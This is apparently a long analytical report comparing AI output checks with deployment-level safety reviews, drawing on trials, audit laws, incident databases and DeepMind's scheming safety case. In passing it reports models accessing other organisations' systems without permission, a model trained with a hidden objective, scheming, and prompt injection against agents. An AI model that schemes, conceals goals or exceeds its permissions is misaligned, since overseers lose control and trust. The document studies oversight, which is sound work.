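*Systematic review and longitudinal analysis of implementing Artificial Intelligence* examined how hospitals introduced software that predicts when patients will deteriorate. Half of the research groups ran a small clinical trial, which lasted ten months on average. Every group that reported fewer deaths had run one. This is encouraging but weak evidence that small trials help, because better-organised hospitals may be more likely both to run a trial and to reduce deaths.

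After launch, reviewers should monitor their own assumptions as well as the outcomes. An outdated assumption contributed to a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Scientists had shown that the catalyst in the reactor did not react with a chemical that operators used to warm it up. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the test, and during a restart the two reacted. Leveson suggests taking such assumptions from the hazard analysis and checking whether they still hold. For the gun alerts, one such assumption would be that someone in the safety office is always on duty to review them.

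Monitoring of this kind seems to be rare in medicine. El Arab and colleagues cite a review of 39 sources on monitoring medical AI, of which only nine described methods that anyone had tested or used in a clinic. Only three dealt with monitoring for fairness.

An organisation should set its stopping conditions before launch, because people find it harder to abandon a system once they have defended it in public. The Australian government kept raising debts under Robodebt for almost three years after heavy criticism began. A useful condition specifies a measurement, a limit and a person with the authority to stop the system. It also needs a fallback, such as more staff at the school gates if the gun alerts are switched off.

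### A randomised trial of breast screening

The best way to find out whether a deployment helps or harms people is to compare it with ordinary practice in a randomised trial. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, software in the trial's AI group gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

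The main question was whether this arrangement would miss more cancers. The researchers counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years. They decided in advance that the rate with AI must be no more than 20% higher than with standard reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for 105,915 women.

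| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |

According to Contemporary OB/GYN (2026), the interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The true rate could therefore be up to 18% higher with AI, just inside the 20% limit. The trial showed that the new arrangement was not much worse by this measure, but did not show that it was better. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the arrangement also reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% without a significant rise in false alarms.

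The trial was also set to stop if an early safety analysis found 3 or fewer cancers detected per 1,000 women in the AI group. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that, among the first 80,033 participants, the rate was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. The limit was low, since detection could have fallen by a third from the standard rate without reaching it.

A test of the software on stored images could not have answered the trial's question. Radiologists may trust a wrong suggestion, as they did in the mammography experiment described earlier, and in MASAI there was often no second radiologist to catch the mistake. Any harm from this would have shown up in the interval cancers. However, the trial cannot separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of marking suspicious areas. Screening with AI found about seven extra cancers for every interval cancer it seemed to prevent.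 Some of the rest may have been slow-growing and would never have caused harm, although *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers this less likely because most were small and invasive. The trial has not shown whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud pilot

A careful review can also end with no system to release. Amsterdam spent years developing Smart Check, a model that would choose which welfare applications to investigate for errors or fraud. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI*, a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, describes the precautions. The city chose a type of model whose reasoning people could inspect, limited it to 15 characteristics that did not include nationality or gender, consulted outside experts and tested for bias.

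In the tests, the first version wrongly flagged migrants more often than other applicants. The city adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, which greatly reduced the difference. But in a live pilot in 2023, the model was biased in the other direction, wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city ended the project after spending about €500,000.

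The review could not produce a fair and useful model, but it kept a bad one out of regular use. The live pilot was essential because the correction had worked on old data. The city might have stopped sooner, since a council representing welfare recipients had objected to the whole idea before the pilot, partly because it doubted that fraud was common enough to justify the system. That objection belongs to the first step of a review, which costs far less than a pilot.

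### Who must carry out a review

The EU's AI Act gives duties both to the companies that provide a high-risk AI system and to deployers, the organisations that use it. Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it seems to present a serious risk.

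Some deployers must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. These include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers that screen applicants with AI are exempt. The assessment must describe how and how often the deployer will use the system, who may be affected, what harm could result, who will oversee the system, and what happens if something goes wrong. It covers much of the first three steps of a review but does not require a local trial.

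These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but amendments this year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and welfare, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. So there is no evidence yet of how well they work.

Canada has more experience. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before using a new system to make or support decisions about people, and they must publish the result. The assessment is a questionnaire whose score places the system at one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision.

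Precautions should count for something, but the department answers the questions itself and earns points for having procedures, without having to show that they work. These points can change who makes the decision. A system with a raw score of 55% is at level III, where a person must decide. If the department earns at least 80% of the available points for precautions, such as consultation and documentation, the score falls by 15% and the system moves to level II, where it may decide alone.

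### Cost and paperwork

Reviews take time and skill. Silent trials of the hospital software lasted 4.4 months on average. MASAI began recruiting in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026, long enough for a developer to replace the software several times. *The silent trial* recommends having enough patients, AI expertise, suitable data storage and a senior clinician to champion the project. A small clinic or school may have none of these and so have to rely on the vendor or on a review by a similar organisation.

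The main criticism is that reviews turn into paperwork. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that carry out risk management as an end in itself, and they count model-focused auditing and documentation among "unvalidated risk-reduction rituals". They argue from past disasters, but other evidence points the same way. At Moerdijk, inspectors checked that Shell had the right written procedures but made only a few spot checks on whether staff followed them. In Baltimore County, officials told investigators that administrators had received training before the gun alerts began but, according to The Baltimore Banner, provided no attendance logs to prove it.

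Legal duties do not guarantee that reviews happen either. Few employers have published the audits that New York City requires for hiring software. By 2024, Joanna Redden and colleagues had listed 303 automated tools in use across Canadian government, but federal departments had published fewer than 30 impact assessments. Many of those tools may not have needed an assessment, so the gap does not measure how many departments broke the rules.

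Leveson blames much of the problem on timing. If a review comes after most of the design work, changes are expensive and everyone is under pressure not to find anything serious. The same applies to an organisation that buys a finished product. Baltimore County has a three-year, $2.6 million contract for its gun alerts, and it could have demanded a change to the cancellation messages much more easily before signing.

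## How could a deployment-level review itself be checked?

A careful review and a careless one can both report no serious hazards. Outputs are easier to check because someone can often compare them with the right answer, such as whether a patient who triggered a sepsis alert has sepsis. Reviewers of a deployment predict that certain harms will be rare, and even if they underestimate the risk, those harms may not occur for years.

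### What a clean record can prove

The 3/n bound described earlier for catastrophes applies to any rare harm. After n uses without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. To show that a system harms fewer than one user in 100,000, an organisation therefore needs about 300,000 uses without harm. A hospital that screens 1,000 patients a day would need 300 days, but a clinic that sees 40 a day would need more than 20 years.

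Even a system that meets the target will often fail this test. If the true rate is one in 200,000, half the limit, the chance of at least one harm in 300,000 uses is 78%. If one harm occurs, the organisation would need about 474,000 uses in total to support the same claim.

The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harm. If people notice only a share d of harms, the bound becomes 3/(n × d), so an organisation that hears about a quarter of them needs 1.2 million uses. Conditions must also stay the same, because a software update or a change in staffing makes the earlier uses weaker evidence. The small clinic would probably see dozens of updates in 20 years. The uses must also represent the people the system will serve. If 300 people each use a diet chatbot 1,000 times, the record contains 300,000 uses, but if 2% of those people have an eating disorder, it covers only six people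 at risk.

A clean record is also weak evidence that the reviewers did their job well, because they may have missed a hazard that has not yet caused harm. Testing their work directly can show sooner whether they miss hazards.

### Five ways to test a review

An organisation can check a deployment-level review by planting known hazards for reviewers to find, having two teams review the same deployment independently, scoring the reviewers' predictions, testing their method on past failures, or comparing later incidents with the hazards they listed. Researchers and auditors have at least partly tried planting faults and repeating reviews on AI. The other three methods are mainly proposals when it comes to reviews of AI deployments.

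People can estimate how many hazards reviewers miss by planting some in the deployment plans. For the school gun alerts, someone could alter a copy of the plans so that cancellations go to a phone nobody answers at night. Even if reviewers found all ten planted hazards, they could still be missing up to 26% of similar hazards, by the same reasoning as the 3/n bound. Real hazards may also be harder to find, because people can plant only the ones they have thought of.

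In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could study the model's weights and training data as well as converse with it. The fourth could only converse with it. The researchers planted the fault in a model rather than a deployment, but the result suggests that a reviewer's access can matter as much as skill.

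New York's state auditors used test cases to check part of an oversight system. New York City requires employers to have certain hiring software audited for bias, and people can report problems through the city's 311 hotline. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software never reached the department that enforces the law. If real complaints failed to reach the department as often, its records would include only a quarter of them.

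Having two teams review the same deployment gives an estimate of how many hazards both missed. Suppose team A finds 20 hazards and team B finds 15, with 10 in common. B found 10 of A's 20 hazards, which suggests that B finds about half of all hazards. Since B found 15, there are probably about 30:

total ≈ (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different hazards (20 + 15 − 10) and probably missed about 5. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch.

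The estimate assumes that the teams don't influence each other, that they examine the same deployment, that everything they list is a real hazard, and that they agree on when two descriptions refer to the same one. Even if all this is true, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 25 to about 36. The estimate also assumes that all hazards are equally easy to find, which is the least realistic assumption. Suppose the 10 shared hazards are obvious ones that any team would notice. The teams then found 10 and 5 subtle hazards with no overlap, so applying the formula to the subtle hazards would mean dividing by zero, and there could be dozens more of them. Teams with similar training are likely to share blind spots, so it helps to choose people with different backgrounds and to treat the result as a minimum.

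The New York state auditors also repeated a review by city staff, who had found one problem in bias audits published by 32 companies. The state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same documents, DLA Piper reports. The comparison showed that the city's checks were poor, though it doesn't show how many problems both reviews missed.

Reviewers can also record predictions before launch. They might give a 5% chance that, within a year, someone calls the police about a gun alert that the safety office has cancelled. One prediction proves little, but out of 200 predictions at 5%, about 10 should come true. If 30 do, the reviewers underestimated the risk. A common score squares the difference between the predicted probability and the result (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), and a lower average is better. If 10 of 200 events happen, a reviewer who gave every event 5% scores 0.0475.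 One who gave 50% to 20 events, including the 10 that happened, and 0% to the rest scores 0.025, because that reviewer was better at telling which events were more likely.

This works for common events such as ignored alerts and late cancellations, but not for disasters, which are too rare to score. The MASAI researchers did something related when they decided in advance how many extra interval cancers they would accept, but they were testing the deployment, not anyone's skill at predicting its problems.

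A fourth check is to give reviewers the plans of a system that later failed, without telling them what happened. The fertilizer plant comparison described earlier tested STPA this way. A version for AI could use the plans for the Kenwood gun alerts as they stood before the 2025 incident. It would be difficult to find reviewers who haven't heard about the incident, particularly if they use AI assistants whose training data may include it. Reviewers should also receive plans for systems that have worked well, because otherwise a team that predicts failure for every system would get a perfect score.

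After launch, an organisation can compare each incident with the dated list of hazards from the review. If the hazard that caused it was on the list, the problem lies in the safeguard or in a decision to accept the risk. If it wasn't, the reviewers missed it. The list has to be specific, since an entry such as "the system may behave unexpectedly" would match almost anything.

Disclosed incidents already provide material for such a comparison. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments. In four cases, Anthropic's models accessed other organisations' systems without permission. An auditor could ask each company for the hazard list it had before its incidents and check whether the list included models reaching beyond their test environments.

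### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023 and was the first law in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses certain software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor each year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 40% / 50% = 0.8. Employers must publish this ratio, but the law does not set a minimum.

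Few employers published anything in the first months. In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched for documents from 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies to them. The law covers software whose score is the only factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Two companies can use identical software and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the score. An employer with no published audit might not use such software, might have decided that the law doesn't apply, or might have done an audit and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell which explanation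 is right.

Employers also have a financial reason to withhold unfavorable audits. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a published audit that shows a large disparity could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive discrimination case. The published audits may therefore show smaller disparities than the unpublished ones.

The published audits also contain little information about how each employer uses its software. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits in 44 reports. The law lets auditors combine data from several employers, so a company can rely on an audit that includes little or no data from its own hiring. Readers often could not tell how much of the data came from that company. If there is too little real data, auditors may use test data. In at least one case,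 they generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the results could not show how the software affected real people.

The required measure can also miss a disparity in the employer's actual decisions. For software that scores applicants, auditors report what share of each group scores above the median. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and those are 140 men and 60 women, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The audit leaves out the employer's cut-off, which is part of the deployment.

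About half the audits (53%) reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, but missing information makes the ratios more uncertain. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the applicants with missing information belonged to one group, which is an extreme assumption. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the others, the figure was 28%.

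In their December 2025 report on the law's first two years, the state auditors called the city's enforcement ineffective. City staff had not used their own workbook for assessing violations or consulted the city's technology office. The department has since agreed to most of the auditors' recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the software. A demonstration could show what cut-off an employer uses and whether its recruiters ever overrule the score, neither of which is likely to appear in a table of ratios.

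Local Law 144 requires a narrow check for bias, not a full deployment-level review, so its record doesn't show that compulsory reviews must fail. The law's weaknesses are fairly specific, and a legislature could fix several of them. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits, a standard format, and a ban on replacing old audits with new ones. A law could also require every employer that uses hiring software to register it, even if the employer believes it is exempt. Any employer not on the register would then either not be using hiring software or be breaking the law.

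### What outsiders needed to know about Google's model

Reviews of advanced AI models often take the form of a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. In 2025 Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. According to DeepMind, doing so would require both great skill at avoiding detection and an understanding of the model's own situation, and tests suggested that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

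*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining this argument. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and could comment on a draft, but the reviewers otherwise worked mostly from public documents. They found that they could not judge whether the model was safe without knowing more about the deployment.

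| What the reviewers needed to know | What remained unclear |
|---|---|
| The purpose of the safety case | Whether DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or published it as research |
| The harm it ruled out | How much damage counted as "severe" |
| The system it covered | Whether this was the model alone or also its memory, tools and safeguards |
| The setting | Which teams would use the model, for what, and who would oversee them |
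| How long it remained valid | What change in the model or its use would bring it to an end |

The answers could change the conclusion. The safety case covered "internal deployment", which could mean use within DeepMind or across Google, a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Gmail. A mistake by a model with access to those products could affect billions of people. DeepMind expected its argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for about four months. But the argument depended on the model not being too good at planning or too aware of its context, and developers were working to improve both abilities in the meantime because customers want them.

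The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that the model did badly on those tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the same abilities in real use. Although DeepMind had designed the tests with a deployment in mind, they gave stronger evidence about the model's responses than about its deployment.

The reviewers also compared past accidents with DeepMind's premise that ordinary oversight stops human employees from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Nobody had to hide anything in either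 case. The CrowdStrike example is strong, but Knight Capital is a weaker one because its loss is below the $1 billion threshold the reviewers chose for severe economic harm.

The reviewers held DeepMind's paper to the standard for a deployment decision without knowing whether the company had used it for one. They called it unusually explicit compared with most public safety arguments for advanced models, and said its gaps reflected the state of the field. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, the method they used. The criticisms may still be right, and anyone can easily confirm most of the omissions, but a team using another method might have emphasised different problems.

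The six reviewers' method is a useful model. Each read the safety case alone and wrote down doubts before discussing it, so that nobody's early opinion would sway the others. Their combined notes already contained much of what the later analysis developed, and reviewers with more relevant experience found more doubts. A team that also counted how many doubts its members had in common could estimate how many it had missed.

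Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to writing a safety case mainly when a model is ready for release. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout their design, and that tests before release are only one part of the evidence. If developers write the argument at the end, it can become "paper safety", a document written to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has criticised safety cases for AI on similar grounds, arguing that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is meant to collect evidence about risk throughout development. Both sides want evidence that could change the decision, so their disagreement is partly about terminology.

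### Who does the checking and what they can see

Auditors have less reason to look hard for problems if the company they are examining chooses and pays them. Local Law 144 requires an auditor with no financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still hires the auditor and can choose a different one next year. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that gave hiring tools "passed" ratings even when it lacked data on the race or sex of the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which it failed a tool. This may be partly because employers don't publish failures, but nobody can check that without the unpublished audits. A regulator could weaken the incentive to overlook problems by assigning auditors, or by having a second auditor repeat a random sample of reviews.

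An independent auditor can do little without access to the relevant information. An employer usually rents its hiring software, so neither the employer nor its auditor can examine the vendor's system and training data. The vendor may not know what employers do with the scores. An auditor of a whole deployment needs information from both, including the system's permissions, records of its use, complaints, and cases where staff overruled it. Usage records are particularly important because they show what people do when nobody is watching, such as whether a clinician who must approve every recommendation spends two minutes or two seconds on each.

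Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict some of this material, such as patients' privacy and security. Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer then disclose that further evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and where possible show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions. They want access to increase with the stakes. Auditors should also choose which records to examine, because a company that selects the sample can leave out the worst cases.

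Some deployments need more scrutiny than others. Car engineers rate a hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often people are exposed to it and how well someone could control the situation. More dangerous hazards require more rigorous safety work. Barrett and colleagues applied these factors to Gemini. Severity was high by DeepMind's own description, exposure could be high if all of Google used the model, and it was uncertain whether people could control the situation. They concluded that the safety case needed a high level of rigour and that DeepMind had not provided its own assessment.

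A similar scale could describe how much an auditor has checked. At the lowest level, the auditor might read only the company's documents. At a higher level, they might examine usage records they selected themselves, and at the highest, run their own tests and return unannounced after launch. Such a scale would make it harder to exaggerate the results of a limited audit. One vendor of hiring software claimed that its bias audit ensured its screening was free of any bias, although the published version apparently didn't report how many applicants were in each group. Companies might advertise the lowest level as a general seal of approval, so the label would have to state what the auditor had not seen.

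On 29 September 2026, six American companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's name for AI. Mascellino describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems. The six companies will soon have to decide how much to show an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements.

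The companies have now agreed to dates, with SpaceX listed in place of xAI. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), they will form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The auditors will therefore be hired up to a month before there are agreed standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing.

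That order could be an advantage if the auditors help shape the standards, although they would later be assessing rules they had helped write. The four layers don't include publishing the auditors' findings or having someone outside the company choose the auditors. A board committee can act on a private report, but outsiders could not repeat the review or compare its list of hazards with later incidents. The accord also concerns developers' controls over their own models, so a hospital or school that buys a model would still need someone to examine its own alerts, staffing and permissions.

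## How should safety effort be divided between the two?

An organisation can't spend the same time and money on both better filters and deployment reviews. A sensible split depends on where effort goes now, where harm comes from, and how much harm further work on each would prevent. Evidence on all three is limited.

### Where effort goes now

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI that five leading companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Within that group, the companies' papers increasingly concerned training and testing models before release. A search of the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words linked to high-stakes topics, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion, matched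 only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

Those percentages are shares of all generative AI papers, so they do not show what share of safety research concerns deployment. The search was also rough, since it counted papers on hallucinations, which are faults in a model's output, and could have missed a study of nurses that did not mention hospitals or clinicians. Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, although companies use both widely, so companies evidently do a lot of safety work that they do not publish in papers.

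Benchmarks have a similar gap. Vishwarupe and colleagues had two coders score 11 benchmarks on eight qualities that matter when people work with a system. None measured whether an answer helped the user check it, for example by citing sources or admitting uncertainty, and neither did five more benchmarks. Only one of the 16 gave even partial credit for letting users influence how the model does a task. Four of them test how a model works with a user, but each covers a different part of the problem. For example, CURATe tests whether a model remembers safety-critical facts about a user, and τ-bench tests whether an agent with tools follows a company's policies.

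Counting benchmarks does not measure effort either, because a developer can run one benchmark thousands of times or never. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that organisations also test deployed systems directly, using usage records and experiments that compare two versions on live users. These tests usually measure what the organisation wants, such as whether people finish a task or come back, and a user who trusts a wrong answer may still do both. Published work on deployments is scarce, but nobody knows how total spending is divided.

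### Where recorded harm comes from

Three public databases collect reports of AI incidents, mostly from the news. Two recent studies drew on all three and reached nearly opposite results.

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assigned a main cause to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. It attributed 59% to human, organisational and deployment failures, 22% to misuse, 15% to the model and 4% to the handling of private data. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,901 incidents involving companies that file reports with the US securities regulator. Using the three layers proposed by Weidinger and colleagues, it traced 58% to the AI system's capabilities, 25% to the system's interaction with people and 17% to wider effects on society.

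Some of the difference comes from the samples. Tesla is among the companies with the most incidents in the second study, and many of its incidents are crashes. Misuse makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues started with but only 8% of the ones they could match to a company's filings, partly because reports of misuse often don't name a company. The categories also differ. Snapchat's chatbot discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, which Jiao and colleagues count as a deployment failure. Under the definitions used here, those replies were faulty outputs, because a reviewer who knew the user's age would have rejected them.

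The search at Kenwood High School shows how hard it is to assign an incident a single cause. Jiao and colleagues code it as a model failure, although they blame its severity on what happened after the alert. They also list the lack of human confirmation as a contributing cause, but the school system's timeline shows that reviewers had already cancelled the alert. Someone coding incidents from news reports can easily miss a detail like this.

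Coders also disagree with each other. On a sample of 150 incidents, the two people who coded causes for Jiao and colleagues scored 0.67 for agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 before drawing firm conclusions. Allmendinger and colleagues used two language models, whose agreement on where a harm arose scored between 0.73 and 0.80. One of the models also agreed closely with a human coder on 100 incidents, but both models were versions of Claude and may share some errors. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), which reviews more than 750 incidents, concludes that some uncertainty of this kind is unavoidable.

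Even perfect coders would have trouble classifying harms that have several causes. Suppose better output checks could have prevented 70 of 100 harms, and changes to the deployment could have prevented 60. Then at least 30 of the harms were preventable either way, but a database that records one cause per incident has to list each of them under only one. The reporting form in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) avoids this by letting people tick several contributing factors, including the model, the deployment context, the user's behaviour and the organisation.

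Researchers can also test a suspected cause by rebuilding the incident. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, did this for 96 incidents involving AI agents. They built two versions of each situation, one with the hazard that reports had blamed, such as a test program connected to a live database, and one without it. Five current models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% of runs without it. The rate without the hazard is low partly because the researchers designed the safe versions so that even a reckless agent should do no harm. The rates with the hazard are more informative. Even the best of the five models made the reported mistake in nearly a fifth of those runs, so choosing a better model would have helped much less than removing the hazard.

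Removing the hazard worked, but so did requiring a simulated user to approve the agent's actions. The models caused no harm under that requirement, so checking single actions can also stop a harm that comes from the deployment. However, the simulated user approved only what the task required, and a tired employee can't be expected to be that strict.

Wang and colleagues also found that the attacks researchers demonstrate differ from the harms people report. Of 89 demonstrations, 76 used prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the agent reads. Of 72 incidents that caused real harm, only 2 involved prompt injection and 62 had no attacker. This suggests that ordinary hazards deserve more attention than they get, although some successful attacks may have stayed secret and existing defences may have stopped others.

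All these counts depend on what reaches a database. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), someone has to notice the harm, connect it with AI, record it and report it, and the database then has to pick up and accept the report. Sudden, dramatic harms to people in English-speaking countries are more likely to reach a database than slow harms spread over many people. Suppose that faulty outputs and bad deployments do equal amounts of harm, but 10% of the harms from faulty outputs reach a database and only 2% of those from bad deployments do. Faulty outputs would then make up 83% of the records.

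Single records can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in 2025 in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries in the AI Incident Database, which together represented between 10,000 and 110,000 conversations. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode as one incident, so Robodebt, with more than 400,000 victims, would count the same as the search of one student at Kenwood.

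For these reasons, no sound estimate exists of the share of AI harm that comes from deployments.

### Is safety a property of the model?

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* that safety effort should move away from models. Their main example is phishing. A phishing email may contain only a request to open a link before a deadline. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so the model could not refuse to write phishing emails without also refusing to write ordinary ones. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, in tools such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

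Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. The essay is mainly about misuse, and they think the argument applies less strongly to problems such as bias and accidents. They also allow exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which models should refuse to produce because the images are harmful whatever anyone does with them.

Cullen O'Keefe replied that May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024). O'Keefe agrees with many of their points but thinks some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its context. Choosing between them takes skill, and a blanket rule against either is unhelpful.

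The two sides therefore disagree mostly about how common the exceptions are. The phishing example is convincing, but the one about biological weapons is weaker. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model would have to refuse all questions about bioengineering to be sure of not helping a terrorist, but a developer does not need to be sure. A filter that blocks only the most specialised questions could still make an attack less likely, and for a harm this severe even a small reduction in risk is valuable. A model without the relevant knowledge would also be safe in this respect wherever anyone deployed it.

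One way to reconcile the two positions is to consider each harm separately. Safety from a harm is a property of the model if the same outputs are harmful in every realistic deployment. This is true of abusive images of children but not of weight-loss advice, which is harmful only in some deployments.

Safety engineers have mostly taken the broader view that safety is a property of the whole system, as *On the Meaning of AI Safety* does. McDermid and colleagues call work on the model "upstream" safety and work on its use "downstream" safety. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a single argument for the whole system, whether the AI does one narrow task or is a general-purpose model. An organisation that accepts this view still has to decide which safety work to fund next.

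### Comparing the next improvement

Suppose a deployment without safeguards would cause 100 equally serious harms a year, 60 from faulty outputs and 40 from the way the organisation has set it up. Output checks already stop 90% of the harms from faulty outputs. Nobody has reviewed the deployment. The organisation can afford one of two equally expensive improvements.

| Next improvement | Harms left before | Harms left after | Extra harms prevented |
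|---|---|---|---|
| Raise output checks from 90% to 95% | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A first review that removes 30% of deployment harms | 40 | 28 | 12 |

The review prevents four times as many. The 30% is a guess, but the review would still prevent more if it removed only 8%. Output checks matter no less for this, since they already prevent 54 harms a year, but further gains from them will be harder to make.

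Each further review also prevents fewer harms than the one before. If each costs the same and removes 30% of the remaining deployment harms, the second prevents 8.4, the third 5.9, the fourth 4.1 and the fifth 2.9. After four reviews, the organisation would do better to improve its output checks.

Incident databases are a poor guide to spending because they record harms that got past the existing safeguards. In the example, outputs account for 60% of the original danger but only 6 of the 46 harms (13%) that remain before either improvement. A low share of output harms may therefore mean that output checks work well.

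But what remains is the right thing to look at when choosing the next improvement. Let r be the share of the remaining harms that come from outputs. Better checks halve those harms, while a review removes 30% of the others, so the review prevents more if:

0.3 × (1 − r) > 0.5 × r, which means r < 37.5%

The incident data cannot settle even this simple choice between the review and better checks. Jiao and colleagues attribute 15% of incidents to the model, which favours the review, while Allmendinger and colleagues attribute 58% to the system's capabilities, which favours better checks. If misuse also counts as an output problem, Jiao and colleagues' figure rises to 37%, almost exactly the point where the two options are equal.

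The answer can also reverse if some harms are much worse than others. Suppose that one of the 60 output harms is a catastrophe as bad as 1,000 ordinary harms. The outputs then carry a danger equal to 1,059 ordinary harms, and raising the checks from 90% to 95% prevents 53 of those on average, compared with 12 for the review. In general, if the catastrophe is as bad as K ordinary harms, better checks win when:

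0.05 × (59 + K) > 12, which means K > 181

This assumes that the checks catch catastrophic outputs as reliably as ordinary ones and that the catastrophe comes from an output. If it comes from the deployment, for example because an agent has permission to delete a hospital's records and all the backups, the review prevents the equivalent of 312 harms and better checks still prevent 3. Severity is a reason to prefer output checks only where a check could recognise the catastrophe, as with an answer that helps someone build a weapon, and a reason to prefer reviews where a permission creates the danger. Neither checks nor reviews do much about a slow loss of control across a whole society.

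### Conditions that favour each

| Condition | Favours output checks | Favours a deployment review |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of a single output | One answer could do enormous damage | Serious damage requires a particular permission or many outputs |
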